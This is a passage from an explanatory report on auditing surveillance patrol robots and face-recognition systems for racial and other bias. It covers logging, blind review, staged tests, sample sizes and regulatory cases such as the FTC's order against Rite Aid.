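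For an alert about someone trying car doors, the city could count a hit when the guard agrees that the person was suspicious, when the police make an arrest, or when an owner reports a theft or a damaged lock. The owner's report is the best of these, because the owner usually doesn't know whom the robot flagged. It will miss thieves who found every door locked, so the city could also have reviewers watch the clips, without seeing the score, and record whether the person tried the doors. The reviews show whether the software identified the act correctly, and the owners' reports show whether the act led to theft or damage. If the software is equally accurate about the act in both groups but the act leads to theft less often in group A, the problem is the rule that treats the act as suspicious, not the detector. The city should choose which outcomes to measure before it looks at any results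 by group.

### Records that begin with a biased stop

Most police data start when an officer stops someone, so they omit people the officer saw but didn't stop. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo warn that if the decision to stop is biased, comparing only the people stopped can seriously understate or entirely hide bias in what officers do after the stop.

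Suppose police stop 100 white people, all in serious situations, and use force against 20 of them. They stop 100 Black people in equally serious situations and use force against 30. They also stop another 100 Black people for trivial reasons that would not have led them to stop a white person, and use force against 10. The records show force in 20 percent of stops for both groups. But police used force 50 percent more often against Black people in serious situations, and they used it against 10 people they should not have stopped.

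Searches have the same problem. In the New York data that Gaebler and Goel used for their simulations, stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon than stopped Black pedestrians. The researchers think biased stops probably explain this, since stopping many Black people on weak grounds lowers the average risk among those stopped. The robust test can still be right about who gets searched after a stop, but it can't show whether the stop itself was fair. The extra low-risk stops also lower the search rate among stopped Black people, which can make the test inconclusive when it would otherwise have found evidence of discrimination. The California findings likewise cover only the decision to search.

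A city would make this mistake with its robots if it tested only how guards respond to alerts. If the software flags many innocent members of group A, guards will dismiss most of those alerts and approach a smaller share of the people flagged in A than in B. The guards could then look lenient towards A even if they approached A's members more readily than B's in similar clips. The test therefore has to start with everyone the robots passed, including the people they never flagged. The log doesn't contain the true outcomes for those unflagged people.

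## Auditing a system in use

An audit, a planned check of a working system, has to cover both the people the robot never flagged and what guards and police did after each alert. The table lists the steps in the order a city could take them.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Check the log | Missing outcomes, impossible matches, uneven settings, staff who exceed their instructions | Offenders the robot missed |
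| Estimate group membership | Differences in alert rates and hit rates | The cause of a difference |
| Review flagged and unflagged clips blind | Acts that the software missed or invented | Intentions, and very rare acts |
| Stage acts with different people | Whether appearance affects alerts | How often such situations arise in normal use |
| Edit one cue in the footage | Which cue changes the result | The effect of a whole neighbourhood |
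| Audit the escalations | Whether staff treat similar alerts differently | Bias in who triggered an alert |
| Compare results with costs and complaints | A fair system that achieves little | Deterrence, and loss of trust |

### What to log

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used the technology to compare customers with a database of suspected shoplifters and sent any match to employees' phones. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, although company policy required them to record one every time. Rite Aid therefore could not calculate how often its alerts were false.

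Errors were evident even in this log. One picture from a Bronx store produced more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for less than 3 percent of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "bad match". An auditor can find such implausible patterns without identifying any customers.

A patrol robot's log should cover:

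- *Every patrol:* the route, the hours and the number of people the robot passed.
- *Every alert:* the act, time, place, clip, score, threshold and software version.
- *Every suppressed alert:* the same details, and who or what stopped it. A suppressed alert met the specification but never reached a guard, perhaps because a filter removed it or someone had muted the camera.
- *Every escalation:* who decided, what their instructions were, what they did, which facts they relied on and what they found. "Unknown" needs to be a separate outcome from "false".

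Suppressed alerts matter because a vendor's staff may discard most of what the software flags. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of flagged objects, so an audit of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools would cover only one flagged object in 25.

A log also needs specific entries and someone to read them. The ACLU of Rhode Island (2026) found that police often gave only a vague reference to "investigations" as their reason for searching Flock's plate-reader database. It also lists known misuses, including one by a Kansas police chief who used the cameras 164 times to track his ex-girlfriend.

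Privacy rules can conflict with auditing. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate-reader data after three minutes, which protects drivers but leaves an auditor almost nothing to check. A city could delete most footage quickly but keep alert clips and a small random sample in a separate store that only the auditor can search.

### Estimating group membership

An audit that used software to record the race of everyone the robot passed would itself be a form of surveillance. The FTC avoided this by comparing stores by the largest ethnic group in the surrounding area. Alerts in areas where that group was Black or Asian were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. For gender, the FTC used the first names of people in the database.

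Comparing alert rates by area can reveal a disparity between groups but understate its size. Suppose robots flag 5 percent of group A and 2.5 percent of group B at every site. A garage where 60 percent of visitors belong to A and the rest to B will have an alert rate of 4 percent, and one where 40 percent belong to A will have a rate of 3.5 percent. The first garage's rate is only about 14 percent higher than the second's, although group A is flagged at twice the rate of group B.

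Reviewers can watch a random sample of clips and note which group each person appears to belong to. They should label these notes with random numbers, store them apart from the alert log, and delete them after counting the totals. Apparent group is a reasonable measure because guards also see only a person's appearance. It won't work for characteristics that are often invisible, such as religion or many disabilities.

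Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance requires annual reports on a technology to identify the race of the people subject to it. The city's privacy commission can waive this requirement if collecting the data would be too burdensome or invasive.

### People the robot did not flag

Statisticians call the missing outcomes for unflagged people the selective-labels problem. The usual remedy is to have people review a random sample of unflagged footage, but this works poorly for rare crimes.

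At a threshold of 0.7, the imaginary city's robots miss six of the 20 thieves among 100,000 passers-by. Four of the six score between 0.5 and 0.7, as do 800 innocent people. The other two are among nearly 99,000 people who score below 0.5. A random sample of 1,000 clips from this last group would have only a 2 percent chance of including either thief.

Finding no thieves in the sample would prove little. If reviewers find none in n clips, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of thieves is below about 3/n. For 1,000 clips, that limit is 0.3 percent, which would allow for almost 300 missed thieves.

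Reviewers should therefore watch many more clips from just below the threshold. In this example, they could watch all 804 and find four of the six missed thieves, if the thefts are visible. They would still need a random sample of low-scoring clips, because a dark garage or a badly trained detector could give a whole group scores near zero. The random sample is also useful for common acts, such as standing beside a car for a long time.

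The reviewers must not know what the system decided. A workable procedure is:

1. Cut flagged and unflagged clips to the same length, remove all scores and markings, and mix them in random order.
2. Have two people separately record what happens, using the city's fixed vocabulary of acts.
3. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and check whether disagreements are more common for one group.

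The TSA's validation of its behaviour checklist lacked this protection. Blinding removes the influence of the machine's verdict but not the reviewers' own prejudices.

### Staged tests and edited footage

In a staged test, actors perform the same act in front of the robot. A *matched pair* is two performances that differ only in the characteristic being tested, with the same act, duration, distance from the camera, lighting and other people in view. To test clothing, one actor can perform the act with and without a hood. Testing skin colour requires different actors, who also differ in height and gait, so the city needs many people from each group and should randomise the order of the performances.

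Suppose the city stages 200 trials in which one person from group A and one from group B each try car doors. The robot flags both people in 90 pairs and neither in 80. In the remaining 30 pairs, it flags only the person from group A 22 times and only the person from group B eight times. If group made no difference, these 30 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same two actors performed all 200, the test would mostly measure the difference between those two people.

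Police in Essex, England, commissioned a staged test of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system identified about half of the people on the watchlist and was more likely to identify men and Black participants. False alerts were extremely rare.

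Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge report, which found six false alerts in 2,251 observations. Four of the six involved Black people, who made up 24 percent of the observations. If false alerts fell at random, Black people would account for four or more of the six about 3 percent of the time. If only three had involved Black people, the chance of a result at least that high would have been 15 percent. The report reasonably called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

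Essex also commissioned a study from the National Physical Laboratory, which used footage from earlier tests for two other police forces and found no statistically significant bias at threshold settings of 55, 60 and 65. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, which gives the Cambridge warning too little weight. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since they used different footage and a test can miss a real difference. Essex paused its deployments after the Cambridge report and later settled on a threshold of 55.

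Edited clips can be matched more closely than clips of actors, but the editing may leave traces that affect the detector. The auditor should therefore also run clips through the same editing process without changing anyone's skin colour or clothing. If those clips produce different alerts from the originals, the editing itself is affecting the alerts.

Neighbourhood cues are much harder to vary because houses, parked cars, street lamps and litter tend to change together. A new background can also change the shadows and the apparent position of the camera. The models in the doorbell study may have reacted to any of these. A city can have the same actors repeat a scene in several garages, but if the system responds differently, the city won't know whether the neighbourhood or the camera was the cause. It can then change one movable cue at a time, such as the lighting or the cars parked nearby.

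### How many alerts a test needs

The number of cases needed in each group to compare two hit rates is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The value 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 gives it 80 percent *power*, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For hit rates of 10 and 16 percent, n is about 490 resolved alerts per group. Detecting a difference between 10 and 13 percent would take about 1,770 per group.

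Few robots produce that many alerts. The car-park robot that raised 22 alerts a month would take almost four years to reach that number if its alerts were split evenly between two groups. A rule that flags people trying car doors and produces two alerts a month would take about 40 years. If guards recorded outcomes for only a third of alerts, as at Rite Aid, these periods would triple, and the recorded third might not be typical.

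Essex Police also checked what happened after real alerts and found no disparity between groups. The force had made just over 120 arrests with the system since August 2024. If an auditor had 60 resolved alerts in each of two groups, and the true rates were 10 percent in one and 16 percent in the other, a test would detect the difference only about one time in six. Finding no disparity in so few cases is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

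Audits therefore need to pool data from several sites or rely on staged tests. Forty-five similar garages could produce enough alerts in a month if they used the same software, rules and threshold. The auditor should compare the groups within each garage before combining the results. Otherwise, a difference between garages could look like a difference between groups. Vendors are in a good position to organise the pooling because they have many customers, but each city would have to agree to share its counts.

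### Separate audits for detection and escalation

In this invented example, the detector passes its audit but the supervisors who act on its alerts fail theirs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the robots passed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 300 | 300 |
| Justified alerts | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Guards sent | 150 | 75 |
| Offences the guards found | 27 (18%) | 24 (32%) |

The robots flag both groups equally often and are right equally often, so the detection audit finds no problem. But supervisors send guards to twice as many people in group A as in group B, and the guards find offences less often in group A. They approach 123 innocent people in group A and 51 in group B. Supervisors are acting on weaker evidence against group A, according to the robust outcome test.

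The auditor can check this by giving the same clips to reviewers who don't know what the supervisors decided. If the reviewers would send guards equally often to both groups, the supervisors' judgement is probably the problem. If they would also send guards to group A more often, the clips may differ in some way that the alert totals don't show.

Rite Aid's staff often went further than they were told to. When an alert came with instructions to observe a customer or offer service, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them. Testing the face-matching software alone would not have revealed this, or the pattern in where Rite Aid installed the system. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40 percent of the stores with face recognition were.

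### What regulators have required

The Rite Aid settlement contains one of the most detailed audit programmes that an American regulator has imposed on a system that flags people as suspicious. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on face recognition (Zahn, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*, 2023). It paid no fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023). According to the FTC, the company also had to delete the customers' images and any algorithms developed from them. A federal judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to a later FTC document.

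If Rite Aid wanted to use a biometric surveillance system after the ban, it first had to assess the risks in writing. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Biased AI systems face the music* that the assessment had to cover accuracy, staff training, the population around each store and whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to services. Rite Aid also had to test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards. DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) adds that the yearly tests had to closely resemble real operating conditions.

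The programme had to check for unequal harm by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability, "alone or in combination", according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. Checking combinations is sensible because a system can treat Black people and women acceptably on average but still treat Black women badly. However, each combined group has less data, so staged tests become more important.

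Rite Aid would also have had to notify customers when it took harmful action because of an alert, and answer complaints within 30 days. Notices help auditors as well as customers, because people rarely report a false alert they don't know about. Under the earlier system, Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition.

The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025, so the programme was never tried in practice. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI plan to review past orders and try to change any that unduly burden AI. The FTC has since set aside an order against another company, Rytr.

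Some states and cities have their own rules. Virginia's 2025 law on plate readers requires police to report how many vehicles they stopped because of an alert, along with the drivers' race, age and gender. Rhode Island had no law governing plate readers in July 2026, so police or the vendor could change their privacy promises at any time, as the ACLU of Rhode Island warned. Oakland's ordinance requires the city council to approve surveillance technology and receive annual reports on it. New York's 2020 POST Act requires police to publish a policy for each technology and accept public comments, but doesn't require the council's approval.

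The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties won't cover every car-park camera, and the European Commission proposed postponing them, along with others.

### What scholars have proposed

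Police departments have little incentive to look for discrimination in their own tools. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) therefore proposes requiring them to publish an impact statement before adopting predictive software. They would have to compare the likely effectiveness and discriminatory effects of the available options and invite public comment. Selbst concedes that a mainly procedural rule would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate.

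*Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* also argues that making suspicion more individualised can increase or reduce discrimination. Adding details about a person makes a generalisation apply to a smaller group, but those details may be more common in one ethnic group than in others. A system can therefore meet the legal requirement for individualised suspicion and still need a separate test for bias.

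Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar process for all public agencies. It starts with a review before purchase, followed by public disclosure, a comment period and a chance to challenge an inadequate assessment. Agencies would then have to renew the assessment, which matters for patrol robots because a software update can change what they flag.

For police robots, Isaacs and colleagues want public dashboards that show what the robots do and whether they achieve their stated goals. Elected lawmakers would authorise narrowly defined robots, and police would have to return for permission to use new models that could do more. New York's police acquired their Knightscope robot and robot dog without the city council's authorisation by paying with forfeited assets. Isaacs and colleagues also propose disclosing where robots operate and possibly requiring a government licence before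 a product reaches the market.

In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) list 25 topics for a model law. They are hopeful that robots can reduce police misconduct, because fewer face-to-face encounters mean fewer chances for abuse. That may be true of a drone that clears up a false report before officers arrive, but a robot that sends officers to more people would increase the chances for abuse.

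### Access, publication and suspension

A city should settle the auditor's rights before it signs a contract. The council, not the police or the vendor, should choose and pay the auditor. The auditor needs the full log, the audit footage, the settings and permission to run staged tests. The vendor could ask to redact narrow details, such as security flaws, but should have no veto over the report. The city should publish the method, the number of cases and the results by group, combining very small groups so that nobody can identify individuals.

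Contracts can make an audit impossible. According to the ACLU of Rhode Island, Flock's newest terms give the company "the exclusive right to determine and control" how and when customers get access to data. A city that accepts such terms can't guarantee that an auditor will get the data.

The city also needs to write down in advance what will suspend the system. Otherwise, officials who want to keep it can decide after seeing a bad result that the result doesn't matter. Reasonable triggers include:

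- staged tests that show a difference between groups beyond a limit set in advance;
- missing outcomes for more than, say, a fifth of alerts;
- a stop or detention that relied only on an alert;
- a change of software or threshold without new tests;
- a late audit, or a refusal to give the auditor access.

Missing records should count against the operator, since otherwise the easiest way to pass an audit is to record nothing. A suspension could cover one rule or one site if the problem is clearly confined to it. Isaacs and colleagues also want vendors to be able to disable robots that an agency misuses. This is a useful backup, but a vendor has a financial reason not to disable a large customer's robots.

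### The objection that audits legitimise surveillance

Some critics argue that an audit makes people ask whether a system is accurate when they should ask whether it should exist, because a detector with equal error rates across groups still watches everyone. Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, wrote after the Essex pause that live face recognition as mass surveillance "has no place in a democracy". In the same sentence, it demanded that police who use the technology at least avoid racial discrimination.

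This objection is strong when an audit covers only bias. According to Big Brother Watch, Essex Police scanned the faces of 2.5 million people, roughly 20,000 for each arrest. Comparing ethnic groups cannot show whether those arrests justify the scanning. Essex's tests could show which threshold to use, but a police force that commissions tests to choose a threshold has already decided to use the system.

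Refusing to audit a system doesn't remove it, and opponents often need the evidence that audits produce. Chicago's inspector general counted ShotSpotter alerts without evidence of a crime, which gave the city information about whether the system was worth keeping. The FTC used Rite Aid's own records to seek a ban. Ending a contract may not end the surveillance either. Denver, for example, is on the ACLU of Rhode Island's list of cities that dropped Flock, but it switched to Axon, another surveillance vendor.

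A council should decide whether it wants a patrol robot before anyone tests which robot is fairest. If it approves one, permission should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the council votes to renew it. The council could vote against renewal even if the robot passes every test for bias, so the audit for that vote should report how many offences the robot helped to resolve, how many innocent people guards approached and what the same money could have bought in lighting or staff.
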